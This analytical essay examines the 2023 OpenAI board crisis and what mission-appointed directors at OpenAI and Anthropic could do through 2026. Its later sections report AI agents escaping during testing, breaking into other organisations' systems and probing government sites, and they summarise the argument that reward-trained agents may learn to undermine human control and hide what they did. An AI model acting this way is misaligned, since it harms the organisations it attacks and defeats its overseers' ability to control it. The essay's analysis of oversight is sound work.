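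There are reasons not to rely too heavily on the review. Taylor and Summers, who got their seats through the deal that brought Altman back, chose the law firm and oversaw its work. OpenAI published only a short summary, and people close to the review have since said that the lawyers never wrote a full report. Zilis testified that this worried her more than anything else about the affair. The lawyers did criticise both sides, so Mowshowitz goes further than the evidence supports when he calls the investigation "mostly fake". But no one can tell from the summary whether the lawyers closely examined the specific claims about Altman's honesty.

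### Were these the wrong people?

Critics of the outside directors blamed the directors' lack of business experience, and some also blamed their links to effective altruism. Some sworn testimony supports the complaint about experience. Sutskever said the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced "in board matters". Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reported that Nadella used the phrase "amateur city".

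However, two of the three outsiders, D'Angelo and McCauley, came from the technology business. The worst misjudgement on record also came from an insider. Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had worked alongside its staff for years, but he said he had not expected them to feel strongly about the dismissal either way. A retired executive who visited a few times a year might not have predicted their reaction much better.

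Suppose the four votes had belonged to people like OpenAI's later directors, such as Nicole Seligman, who was Sony's general counsel, and Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who ran the Gates Foundation. They would probably have hired lawyers and asked Altman for his side first. They might then have kept him on stricter terms, such as requiring written proof of every safety approval and appointing an independent director as chair. Keeping him would have avoided the crisis that followed his dismissal. But it would have been better for the mission only if closer supervision could correct Altman's conduct, and the directors who voted against him no longer believed it could.

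The new board unanimously endorsed Altman after the review. But its members already knew that most of the staff had threatened to leave over his removal, so the endorsement is weak evidence of how they would have responded to Sutskever's memo in October 2023.

### Six directors instead of nine

The vacancies don't explain the failure well, because the board might not have dismissed Altman at all if those seats had been filled. The table is based on the assumption that each decision needed a majority of all directors in office.

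| Time | Directors | Votes needed | Known votes for dismissal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start of 2023 | 9 | 5 | No vote held |
| 16 November 2023 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| After Altman and Brockman left the board | 4 | 3 | 3, once Sutskever had changed his mind |

On the old board of nine, the four who signed would have needed one more vote. Hurd seems unlikely to have joined them, since Altman later thanked him for his help during the crisis. Hoffman was an investor in OpenAI and sat on Microsoft's board. After the dismissal he asked around for evidence of a serious offence, such as embezzlement, and found none. Zilis might have been persuadable, since the ChatGPT launch had troubled her, as had a possible deal between OpenAI and Helion, a nuclear energy company in which Altman and Brockman had invested. Yet when she heard about the dismissal, she sent Altman a message of support.

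After Sutskever signed the employees' letter, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner still had three of the board's four votes. They could have kept Shear as chief executive, appointed more directors and refused to negotiate. They gave way because of what refusing would have done to the company, and a fourth or fifth loyal vote would not have changed that.

A larger board could have handled the practical work better. Three outsiders with other jobs had to deal with Microsoft, the staff, the press and Altman's advisers while looking for a chief executive. If the board had filled its empty seats with independent directors, one might have run the company for a few months, and another might have known Nadella well enough to call him before the announcement. But new directors would have needed at least one insider's vote, and Altman had little reason to support candidates who might vote against him.

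### What the directors had not prepared

The directors had weeks to prepare but left most of the obvious work undone. As far as Sutskever knew, they did not check his memo with the people it named. He said that checking "didn't occur to me" and that he had since learned to investigate further when he receives second-hand information. The directors also gave Microsoft no time to react and had no detailed explanation ready for employees.

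The directors' most damaging mistake was failing to ask Murati beforehand whether she would defend their decision in front of the staff. She had supplied much of the evidence, so they had some reason to expect that she would. Toner testified that Murati was instead "remarkably passive" and would not tell her team that her own complaints had contributed to the decision. According to Toner, she was unwilling to stay on as interim chief executive unless the board could make its decision look legitimate. "She was waiting to see which way the wind would blow," Toner said, "and she didn't realize that she was the wind." Robertson and colleagues report Murati's view that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted". Whoever was more at fault, if the directors had asked her and she had said no, they would have known before Friday that they needed someone else.

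Different directors with the same legal powers could have done at least three things differently. They could have commissioned an inquiry first, so that they had findings to show Microsoft and senior staff. They could have recruited a successor whom researchers respected. They could also have waited until a planned share sale closed, when employees would have had less to lose. In November 2023, Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, was about to lead a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion and would let many employees sell shares for millions of dollars.

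Each of these steps carried risks. A full inquiry needs access to company messages and interviews with executives, so Altman would have heard about it within days and could have started gathering support while he was still in charge. If the board had waited for the share sale, investors would have bought shares in a company whose chief executive it was secretly planning to dismiss, and they might well have sued. The directors had reason to value secrecy, but they seem to have treated it as a substitute for support, and it stopped being useful once they announced the dismissal.

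Better preparation is the change most likely to have given the board a chance. Murati's backing alone might have kept some senior staff from leaving over the first weekend, before employees wrote their letter. It is much less certain that better preparation would have been enough, because employees would still have had jobs available elsewhere.

### The power to leave

Employees can rarely resign together because each has to find a new job and worry that colleagues will change their minds and stay. Microsoft removed both problems when it offered jobs to everyone at once. Anyone who signed the letter could expect to keep working with the same people, under Altman, at a company with plenty of computing power.

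Many employees also stood to lose money if Altman did not return. Thrive put its investment on hold within hours of the dismissal and signaled that the deal would go ahead only if he came back. No one can say how much this influenced the signatures. The employees wrote that the board had undermined OpenAI's mission, and many of them probably meant it. Others signed after colleagues called and pleaded with them. McCauley testified that the directors heard Altman and Brockman were phoning staff to say there had been "an evil coup".

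The fourth vote belonged to Ilya Sutskever, an employee who had about $4 billion in vested OpenAI shares at the time. He said in his deposition that he was not concerned about losing them, and at the trial he said he wanted Altman back because he did not want OpenAI to be destroyed, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

Microsoft was the board's strongest opponent, but also a partner it could not do without, because it supplied the computing power OpenAI needed to train and run its models. Zilis recalled Nadella saying that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them", which she found terrifying. Nadella described his offer to hire OpenAI's staff as a defensive step. He testified that he had feared the employees would leave en masse, which would be bad for both companies, according to The American Bazaar (2026). That is believable, since Microsoft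 had invested billions in OpenAI and would have lost much of the benefit if the researchers had scattered among its rivals. Murati shared this fear and urged Nadella to make a public statement so that researchers would not go to Google DeepMind or to Musk. But his offer also meant that the staff could reject the board's decision with little risk to themselves.

Nobody knows how many employees would have left if the board had held firm, because the employees never had to act on their threat to quit. Signing a letter is easier than moving to Microsoft, and some researchers had joined OpenAI precisely because it was not a large technology company. If the directors had held out for two weeks, perhaps half of the staff would have stayed. But the directors could not have found out without risking the whole company, and losing even a third of the best researchers would have done great damage.

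If the board had held out and most of OpenAI's staff had moved to Microsoft, they would have continued the same research at a company with no directors appointed to protect a mission. The board would have kept full authority over OpenAI but lost oversight of that research. Its powers covered the organisation, its property and its contracts, but the people who knew how to build the models were free to leave. Different directors could have prepared better and so faced a smaller revolt, but they would have had no legal means of stopping one. The leverage of employees and Microsoft therefore explains the reversal better than anything about the four directors who voted to remove Altman.

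Sutskever recalled a meeting at which executives told the board that destroying OpenAI would be inconsistent with its mission, and Toner replied that it would be consistent. She was right on a literal reading, because the mission is for AGI to benefit humanity and does not require OpenAI to survive. Sutskever said he could imagine agreeing with her in extreme circumstances, but that in November 2023 his answer was "definitely" no. A director who disagreed with him would have had to believe that breaking up the leading AI company would slow the whole field or make the company's successors more careful. There was little reason to expect either, because Microsoft was ready to hire everyone.

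### Did the mission gain or lose?

The people who brought Altman back say they saved the mission. Shear, whom the board had chosen to replace him, called the outcome "the pathway that maximized safety alongside doing right by all stakeholders", according to Fortune (2023). Murati testified that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Altman said he could have had an easier and richer life at Microsoft but returned because he cared about the mission and the people.

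They can also point to reforms the new board made in March 2024, when it strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy, set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline and created a committee on mission and strategy. Those changes respond to several of the old directors' complaints, including those about Altman's outside investments. At the trial, OpenAI's lawyers also cited the nonprofit's stake in the company, by then worth about $200 billion, and one of them asked whether there was any part of the mission that OpenAI could not afford to pursue.

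The departed directors and their supporters judge the outcome differently. McCauley said she had come to doubt that the nonprofit was exercising meaningful oversight, just as the stakes for safety were about to rise. 97.9 WEVE reported that Sutskever still thought in 2026 that Altman's conduct had been "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI. Murati, who had fought for Altman's return, testified that he kept telling people what they wanted to hear after he returned.

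Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, worried that the new directors lacked the safety experience of the old ones. In 2024 the company disbanded her team, which studied how to prepare for AGI, and the Superalignment team, which worked on keeping advanced AI under human control. She told the jury it would be hard to achieve the mission without that kind of work. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify on nonprofit governance, said a board should not tolerate a chief executive who gives it unreliable information, even if the product turns out to be safe. His opinion assumed that Musk's lawyers could prove their version of the facts.

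The fate of OpenAI's safety teams is the most concrete evidence that the mission suffered, but it is hard to attribute to the board's failure to remove Altman. OpenAI had promised its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023. According to Mowshowitz, four people who worked on or closely with the team told the New Yorker that it received between 1% and 2%, though OpenAI disputes this. If the four are right, OpenAI was already starting to fall short of its promise while the old directors were in office, and the directors had not corrected this. If they had succeeded in removing Altman, they would have had the authority to enforce the promise and a new chief executive who owed them the job.

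The failed removal most clearly weakened the board's power to fire the CEO. Altman had once called that power important, but since November 2023 everyone at OpenAI has known that the staff and a large investor can reverse such a decision within days. Any later director who wanted to fire Altman would first have to find out how many employees would stay, and it would be hard to ask them without him hearing about it.

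## Would directors skilled in public relations have changed the outcome?

Many people blamed the defeat of OpenAI's board on bad communication. The directors "almost imploded the company" by failing to explain themselves to employees, investors and the media, according to Axios' *OpenAI’s saga highlights dangers of communication failures* (2023). If that is right, a director who knew how to handle staff and the press might have helped more than another AI expert or executive.

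### What the board said, and to whom

The board gave its first public explanation on Friday 17 November. In the announcement, OpenAI (2023) said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board's ability to do its job, but gave no example. The table adds the main messages of the next two days, as Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* and Field report them.

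| Day | Speaker | Message |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Friday | The board, to the public | Altman was "not consistently candid" |
| Friday or Saturday | Ilya Sutskever, to a meeting of all staff | The removal was necessary "to make sure that OpenAI builds AGI that benefits all of humanity" |
| Saturday | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer, in a memo to staff | The decision had nothing to do with malfeasance, finances, business, safety, security or privacy, and was due to "a breakdown in communication between Sam and the board" |
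| Sunday | The board, in a second statement | Altman's "behavior and lack of transparency" had undermined its ability to supervise the company |
| Late Sunday | Emmett Shear, the new interim chief executive, on X | The board did not remove Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety" |

An employee who followed this could easily have ended up more confused than on Friday. Some staff took Sutskever's remark to mean that OpenAI was developing AI too fast. Lightcap and Shear then ruled out safety as the reason for the firing, and Lightcap, who was not a director, made it sound like a misunderstanding. Platformer concluded that the statements together came close to exonerating Altman. The board's Sunday statement was clearer than its first but still contained no example, and Mira Murati told Microsoft's Satya Nadella that she was not putting her name on it.

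The directors said very little to the people they most needed. Microsoft had almost no notice, and Helen Toner testified that the board had sought no input from Microsoft, other investors or customers, as Elizabeth Lopatto of The Verge reports. The board even asked Murati to replace Altman without at first telling her why it had dismissed him, according to reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal that Mowshowitz summarises in *OpenAI #12*. At one meeting, Murati and other executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain the decision or resign, and said the executive team would otherwise quit, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*.

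The explanation for Altman's firing remained vague after the crisis. In December 2023 Toner told the Wall Street Journal that the problem had been a lack of trust, but she declined to give specific reasons, according to The Decoder. She gave a list of examples on a podcast in May 2024, six months after Altman had returned as CEO.

### Why the directors kept quiet

In that podcast interview, which appears in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*, Toner said the directors told almost nobody except their legal team before the dismissal because they believed Altman would "pull out all the stops" if he suspected anything. This secrecy explains why Microsoft had no warning, but not why the announcement was vague, because the directors had been discussing the matter for several weeks and could have drafted a better one among themselves.

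After dismissing Altman, the directors felt they could not reveal that Murati had given them some of their most detailed evidence, according to a passage from Hagey's book quoted in Reece (2025). They had also "banked on Murati calming employees". Their plan therefore relied on her to defend a decision they would not explain, and they withheld the explanation largely to protect her. Mowshowitz points out that this was no reason to withhold it from Murati herself.

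Toner also said that employees were afraid of Altman because they had seen him retaliate against critics. Giving an example that identified an employee could have exposed that person to retaliation if Altman came back, as he did. This account comes from someone who lost to Altman, but the directors' caution makes sense if they believed it.

Some commentators have guessed that lawyers told the board to say as little as possible. That would be ordinary advice, since Altman could have sued over a false accusation. Toner mentions the board's legal team but not what it advised. Fortune (2023) reports her account of pressure from a lawyer at OpenAI, who told her that the dismissal might bring down the company and that she would breach her fiduciary duties if she did not resign immediately. Someone with experience of such disputes might have recognised this as a negotiating tactic. Toner did not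 resign immediately, but the pressure gave her another reason to be careful about what she said in public.

### Could the board have told a better story?

To win people over, a skilled communicator would have needed evidence the board could disclose, and the directors had more of it than they used. They could have described several problems without mentioning Murati:

- The board learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter.
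- Altman had not told the board that he owned OpenAI's startup fund.
- Altman told the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one.
- Altman told Sutskever that Tasha McCauley thought Toner should leave the board. McCauley had said no such thing, according to Hagey's reporting.

Toner conceded that Altman could always offer an innocent-sounding explanation for any single incident, as he did for the startup fund. Publishing the list might therefore have started four separate arguments, when the directors' complaint was about the pattern. The story about McCauley was probably the most serious, because Altman appeared to be manipulating the board to remove one of its members. But Sutskever, the witness to what Altman had said, changed sides on Monday.

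The safety approvals would have made a better opening example. It is easy to understand, the committee's records could have confirmed it, and it concerned work many employees cared about. Victor, Palazzolo and colleagues report in *Before OpenAI Ousted Altman, Employees Disagreed Over AI ‘Safety’* that staff had been arguing before the dismissal about whether the company was developing AI safely enough. If the board had published this example on Friday, Lightcap could hardly have told staff on Saturday that the decision had nothing to do with safety.

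A careful communicator would also have left out weak claims. Toner said in 2024 that Y Combinator, the startup investor Altman used to run, had fired Altman. Its co-founder Paul Graham replied that Altman had to choose between running Y Combinator and OpenAI, and chose OpenAI. A dispute like that in November 2023 could have discredited the board's better evidence.

The directors would have needed to prepare all of this before Friday. Microsoft made its offer to Altman late on Sunday, and employees signed their letter on Monday. By then Altman also had well-known public supporters. Harihar, in *Executive communications lessons from OpenAI’s firing of Sam Altman*, names the heads of Box and Airbnb among them, while nobody of similar standing spoke up for the board. Harihar is a public relations executive with a professional interest in finding that the board needed more public relations, but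 he is right about the imbalance.

Some of the people most likely to support the board had a reason to stay silent. Former employees had signed agreements not to criticise OpenAI and could lose their vested shares if they broke them, according to Fortune (2024). A safety researcher who had left because of Altman might have been the board's best witness, but could have lost a lot of money by speaking up. The board probably had the authority to waive these agreements, but it is unclear whether it knew about them.

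### Would an explanation have changed minds?

Platformer argued at the time that the board "was never going to win a fight" with Altman, even if it had communicated well. He was popular with staff, and ChatGPT's success had made the nonprofit an afterthought to most of them. Many also stood to make money from the planned share sale. If this is right, the employees had made up their minds before Sutskever spoke to them.

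Evidence suggests that the directors could have persuaded some employees. The employees' letter objected to "the process through which you terminated Sam Altman", and the executives' ultimatum allowed the directors to explain the decision instead of resigning. Not everyone who signed the letter did so out of loyalty to Altman. Rosie Campbell, from OpenAI's safety staff, later told the jury she signed because she feared that without him, OpenAI's staff would end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety.

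But Campbell's reason for signing casts doubt on the idea that a better explanation would have saved the decision. She signed because of what she expected to happen if Altman stayed away, not because she thought the board was wrong about him. More details about his conduct would not have changed that expectation.

No announcement could have told Murati or Sutskever, the two employees who knew most, anything important about Altman that they did not already know. At around 2:30 on Monday morning, Murati texted Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons". In the same exchange she said she hoped Nadella could help to undo the decision. Sutskever had written the memo against Altman. Both still signed the letter, and both later testified that they had feared for OpenAI's survival.

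Staff therefore needed to hear how OpenAI would survive without Altman at least as much as why he had gone. Toner recalled that people inside the company heard that either Altman would return at once with a new board of his choosing or the company would be destroyed. She said these were never the only options, but the directors did not offer employees a credible alternative. A well-written statement would not have been enough, because the directors also needed a commitment from Microsoft to keep supplying computing power, an investor willing to go ahead with the share sale, and a chief executive whom researchers respected.

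Nadella's message to Microsoft's customers is a useful comparison. Customers were asking whether everything would crumble if OpenAI disappeared, and he replied in an interview with the journalist Kara Swisher that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them." At the trial he explained that he had meant Microsoft's computing power, its products and its own access to OpenAI's models. He addressed the customers' worry without discussing whether Altman deserved to lose his job, and they had reason to believe him because Microsoft had the things he described.

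A director good at persuasion might have helped to get similar commitments for OpenAI's staff, but mainly by negotiating in private before the announcement. Better explanations alone would probably have made the revolt smaller or slower. The board might also have kept Murati's support by speaking to her properly beforehand. Altman would probably still have returned, because staff would have had Microsoft's offer. But the directors might have got better terms for his return, such as a promise to publish the full findings of the investigation into his conduct.

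### A director or a hired adviser?

A board can hire an adviser to write a statement, prepare answers for employees and work out whom to call first. It needs its own adviser because a company's communications staff work for the chief executive. OpenAI's directors seem not to have had one before the announcement, since Toner said they told almost no one except their legal team. An adviser bound by confidentiality would have added little to the risk of a leak.

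The harder problem is that the directors did not know they needed a crisis adviser. According to *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (Gerut, 2024), the law firm WilmerHale concluded that they had not realised the dismissal would "destabilize" the company. A director who had been through a disputed dismissal could have asked in October how staff would react and what the board could show them.

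Directors also make decisions that an adviser cannot make for them. Goldman, in *How OpenAI so royally screwed up the Sam Altman firing*, suggests that a more typical board would have involved Microsoft, informed employees and worked with Altman on a dignified exit. Those are choices about how to remove someone, which come before any choice about wording. These steps would also have warned Altman, which the directors were trying to avoid, so someone with a vote had to decide whether the risk was worth taking.

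OpenAI's board in 2023 therefore needed both a hired adviser and a director with experience of this kind of conflict. A lawyer who had handled executive departures, or a former head of a university or hospital, might have been at least as useful in that seat as someone from public relations. Choosing a director mainly for their communication skills also has a drawback on a small board. The board might need those skills for one week in several years, but the director would vote on everything else too, including safety.

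Research on directors with marketing experience does little to change this conclusion. Whitler, Krause and Lehmann (2018), in *When and How Board Members with Marketing Experience Facilitate Firm Growth*, examined more than 60,000 biographies of directors at large and medium-sized American companies. Fewer than 3% of the directors had managed marketing, and companies with such a director tended to grow revenue faster. Growing companies may attract marketers, so the link does not prove the directors caused the growth. Revenue is also a poor measure of success for a mission-appointed director, who may sometimes have to accept slower growth. Marketing experience is mostly about understanding customers, while OpenAI's board lost the support of its employees and main partner.

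Research on how people react to explanations fits the OpenAI case more closely. *To Justify or Excuse?* (Shaw, Wild and Colquitt, 2003) combined results from 54 samples of people affected by decisions, many of which were unwelcome. People who received an explanation, especially an adequate one, generally thought the decision was fairer and were more willing to cooperate. Explanations had stronger effects after bad outcomes. This supports the view that the board's vagueness made the revolt worse.

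The study also found that excuses, in which decision-makers say that circumstances forced the decision, worked better than justifications, in which they accept responsibility and appeal to a higher purpose. OpenAI's directors mostly offered a justification, saying they were defending the mission. An excuse may have been more persuasive, but it would have been dishonest, because nobody had forced them to act. The research was about unwelcome decisions in general, and few of the people in it would have had another employer ready to hire their whole team. It also measured how people felt and behaved, so it cannot show whether a better explanation would have helped the mission.

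### Public relations in place of oversight

Skill in public relations can also help a company look well governed without changing what it does. The classic study, *The Symbolic Management of Stockholders* (Westphal and Zajac, 1998), examined large American companies that announced plans to tie executives' pay to long-term results, a reform that investors wanted. Share prices tended to rise after the announcements, even at companies that did not go on to use the plans, and they rose more when the company described its plan as a way to align managers with shareholders. Investors had money at stake and could check what executives were paid, yet they still rewarded the announcement. The public would find it much harder to check whether an AI company's safety committee had asked difficult questions.

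OpenAI shows hints of the same problem. After Toner's podcast interview, the board's chair, Bret Taylor, said he was disappointed that she "continues to revisit these issues". He cited WilmerHale's conclusion that Altman's dismissal was not based on concerns about product safety, and added that more than 95% of employees had asked for Altman's return. Taylor did not address Toner's accusation that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety procedures.

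Taylor may simply have thought that arguing in public would harm the company. Many chairs would have done the same, and a board can defend a chief executive in public while questioning him closely in private. But the more firmly a chair defends him, the more embarrassing it becomes to dismiss him later. A director skilled at reassuring people could make that problem worse.

The agreements that kept former employees quiet were a cruder way to protect OpenAI's reputation. Fortune reports that they were a key reason few people spoke up about their doubts. The agreements did nothing to make OpenAI safer, and they made it harder for outsiders, and possibly directors, to learn about problems. A director with a background in public relations might have seen how bad the agreements would look if journalists found out, as happened in May 2024. The company could then have dropped them earlier, or hidden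 them better.

Mission-appointed directors therefore need to be able to explain a decision, but it matters whether outsiders can check the explanation. If OpenAI's board had published the safety committee's record of what it had approved, employees could have compared it with what Altman told the directors. Employees could not tell from Taylor's statement whether the new board had investigated Toner's claim and found it false, or had never looked into it.

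## What have mission-appointed directors at OpenAI and Anthropic done since 2025?

Zico Kolter, who chairs the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, testified at a trial in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model. This is the best evidence that a mission-appointed director has slowed an AI company down. For most other events since OpenAI restructured in October 2025, outsiders have to guess what the directors did.

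The table sorts the main episodes by the evidence that directors influenced them. "Documented" means testimony, a filing or an announcement records what directors did. "Reported" means the evidence is a second-hand account. "Inferred" means the case for their influence rests on their power or opportunity to act.

| Company | Episode | Evidence of directors' influence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Delays to models before release, up to May 2026 | Documented |
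| OpenAI | Release of the Astra model, around the start of September 2026 | Inferred |
| OpenAI | Two pauses in training, August and September 2026 | Inferred |
| Anthropic | Election of four directors by the Trust, 2024 to 2026 | Documented |
| Anthropic | Dispute with the US Department of Defense, February 2026 | Inferred |
| Anthropic | Limited release of Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Reported |
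| Anthropic | Filing for the share offering, October 2026 | Documented |

### What OpenAI promised the attorneys general

The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object to OpenAI's restructuring in return for commitments. Under the agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), the Safety and Security Committee oversees safety in both the development and the release of models. The Foundation and the company also had to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over what the company does in this area. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) describes this right as the most important improvement on OpenAI's first plan. But the agreement defines the committee's authority partly by referring to an unpublished resolution that the nonprofit's board passed in September 2024.

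The agreement is clearer about the committee's power to halt releases than about its power over training and internal testing. The committee reviews the company's training and testing practices and can require "mitigation measures", which might include stopping a training run, but the agreement's only example is halting a release. This difference mattered in 2026 because OpenAI was still testing the models that broke into other organisations' systems.

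Under a lesser-known commitment, the company must give the Foundation the research, models and staff it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. The part-time committee could therefore check what managers tell it by demanding a team of engineers to repeat a safety test. Those engineers would still work for the company they were checking, but the Foundation can afford to hire its own as well.

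The attorneys general also get regular access. Senior managers must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter, and members of the Foundation's mission and strategy committee must be available twice a year. The agreement does not require anyone from the Safety and Security Committee to attend. When OpenAI gives notice of a major transaction, the attorney general can hire experts to review it at OpenAI's expense, but has no similar right when there is a safety incident.

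Not For Private Gain reports that shareholders can also remove the company's directors by a two-thirds vote, although shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. The Foundation held 26% of the shares in October 2025. If it opposed a removal, and if votes were proportional to shares, removing the director would take about 90% of the other shareholders' votes. Investors are unlikely to reach that level unless something has angered nearly all of them, and the Foundation would still choose the replacement.

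The Foundation's finances are a subtler problem. It holds a warrant that entitles it to extra shares only if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, or about 17% a year. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed even when caution would be better for the public. The committee's members do not receive the money themselves, but they sit on the board of a charity that could do much more with it.

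The Delaware Department of Justice also required the company to follow the principles of OpenAI's 2018 charter, which include a promise to stop competing with, and start helping, a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. The closest OpenAI has come to doing this was its brief merger talks with Anthropic in November 2023. Not For Private Gain welcomes the promise but points out that it is missing from the company's certificate of incorporation, so it does not legally bind the company. The promise also depends on someone at OpenAI acknowledging that a rival is both ahead and trustworthy. In the restructuring, the nonprofit gave up the right it had reserved to govern AGI itself, and now has only its safety powers and its power over the company's directors.

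### Has the committee delayed or stopped a release?

When the restructuring took effect, a critic named Weissman called the nonprofit's control "illusory", saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. Kolter's testimony seven months later, which also covered many less formal delays, is at least some evidence that it has.

Kolter testified under oath and was in a position to know. But OpenAI was defending itself in that trial against the charge that it had abandoned its mission, so evidence of an active safety committee would help its case. Those models would presumably have come out sooner without the committee. Whether the public would have been any worse off depends on what OpenAI did with the extra time. The committee did its job well if OpenAI used the delay to remove a dangerous ability, but the delay made no difference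 if OpenAI only finished a document that nobody then acted on.

The committee's power also makes it responsible for the releases it allows. In September 2026, *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026), a TechCrunch article republished by Ammon News, described the committee as having the final say on new models, including Astra, which OpenAI had released the week before. By then everyone on the committee knew that OpenAI's models had escaped during testing. The members either approved Astra or chose not to stop it. OpenAI would almost certainly have released Astra without them, perhaps earlier or with fewer safeguards, but it is hard to tell from the finished product whether they made that difference.

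### The escaped agents and the pauses in training

OpenAI paused part of its training weeks after disclosing that its models had broken into Hugging Face. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had also shifted resources towards safety. OpenAI said the move was meant to ensure the technology's safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026).

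*In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covers the first reports under a new disclosure framework. On 25 September, OpenAI said it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had behaved unexpectedly while searching US government websites. Hours later it paused training of its latest models, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press report. OpenAI said it would resume only when confident it had "additional safeguards", and that it expected to have to pause again.

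Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, defended the company in an interview with MIT Technology Review, which *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises. He said the known escapes came from one cluster of activity in May and June, involving a few models and flawed testing procedures that OpenAI had since dropped. He added that the company had moved 5–10% of its computing resources away from training and now monitored all training runs, not just models already in use. But on the day of the interview, OpenAI published a report on another escape, the first since it took preventive measures.

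Directors may have pushed for any of these changes, but managers had plenty of their own reasons to make them. The Australian government complained that OpenAI had taken 84 days to tell it about a breach of its health-care system, and lawmakers were pressing AI companies to slow down. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public. NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reported on 12 September that OpenAI would delay the sale. Boards normally decide when to offer shares, so directors probably took part in that decision, but Altman was by then calling for slower development himself. The pauses would probably have happened even with a passive committee, though an active one may have made them longer or broader.

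The committee's work before the incidents is more open to question. Since 2024, its job had included reviewing how OpenAI developed its models. Yet Chen described monitoring all training runs as a new measure, which implies that OpenAI had not monitored all of them earlier in 2026. The committee may never have asked about this, or it may have asked and accepted the company's answer, which would have been reasonable if nobody expected a model to escape during a test. If the committee had insisted on full monitoring in 2025, OpenAI might have noticed the Hugging Face attack while it was happening, instead of a week later. As of 10 September, Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents, and OpenAI had not answered TechCrunch's request for his views.

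In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, which again tested how far the committee's authority extends. Managers normally make staffing decisions, but the committee has a right to approve actions "relating to safety and security". That could arguably include dismissing people who do that work, depending on the wording of the committee's contract with the company. The committee also has a practical reason to care about such dismissals, because it works part-time and depends on staff to tell it what managers leave out. It had just lost another potential source. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Robinson, who led transparency work on the safety team, had resigned and argued in The Atlantic that AI companies should run like nuclear plants.

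### Why Paul Christiano joined

The Foundation announced Christiano's appointment on 9 September, between the two pauses. He wrote that he was joining because "if OpenAI rises to the occasion we could significantly reduce risk". He stressed that this was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular.

Christiano argues that because developers reward AI agents for completing tasks, the agents learn to get as much reward as they can. He says researchers have long feared that this could teach agents to undermine human control, seek power and hide what they had done, and that the recent incidents suggest the danger is real. He expects the danger to grow if AI takes over AI research. He thinks the first six months after full automation could bring more progress in algorithms than the almost ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind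 today's language models.

Christiano thinks governments will have to coordinate to bring the risk down to an acceptable level. But he says developers can do a lot without them by slowing down when necessary, publishing evidence about risks and how well their safeguards work, and agreeing on common standards. Outsiders can at least partly check whether developers do these things.

OpenAI did two of them within a month of Christiano's appointment, when it paused training and disclosed more incidents. The first reports under the new disclosure framework came out only eight days after his appointment, too soon for him to have had much to do with designing it. He may have influenced the pause, but OpenAI had already paused training once before he arrived, he was one member of a committee, and the company was under heavy public pressure. A clearer sign of his influence would be OpenAI making a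 sacrifice that its managers had previously refused to make.

He also said in his statement that he was encouraged that the other committee members, the board and the company's leaders were "taking these issues seriously". New directors usually say polite things about their new colleagues, so this is weak evidence of what the committee had done.

### What Anthropic's trustees can do, and when

Anthropic's trustees have no power to halt a release. Anthropic (2026) calls the Trust "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI", but if managers reject the trustees' advice, the trustees can only remove directors, elect new ones and wait for the new board to overrule or dismiss the chief executive. This might work in a long dispute about the company's direction, but in a dispute over one model, customers would already be using the model by the time the new board acted.

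The trustees' everyday influence therefore depends on whether managers consult them. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reports that they advise the company's leaders on major decisions, especially those about AI's risks and its effects on society. They can also request information, and they receive advance notice of some major steps, which loops suggests is meant to let them act through their directors in time. The known examples are transfers of models or shares, not ordinary releases.

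The trustees can also address the public through Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to publish every year. The report assesses Anthropic's progress on five aims, from solving the technical problems of AI safety to sharing AI's benefits with everyone, and ends with about two pages of commentary from the Trust. The trustees could use the commentary to say where they disagreed with managers, although they would do so in a report that the company publishes about itself.

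### What the Trust's directors have done

The Trust's best-documented action is its choice of directors, who now hold important posts. According to KSL, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee, and Reed Hastings is the lead independent director. Neither committee member has worked in AI research, but Narasimhan runs a company that has to test drugs before it can sell them, which is useful experience for questioning a plan to release a new model. Without the Trust, founders and investors would have chosen the directors for these posts, and they might have chosen similar people, since executives from large companies are the usual candidates.

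The October 2026 filing for Anthropic's share offering is a rare public record of what these directors were willing to support. US law requires a majority of a company's directors to sign such a filing. The Trust appointed three of Anthropic's six directors, so at least one of those three must have signed.

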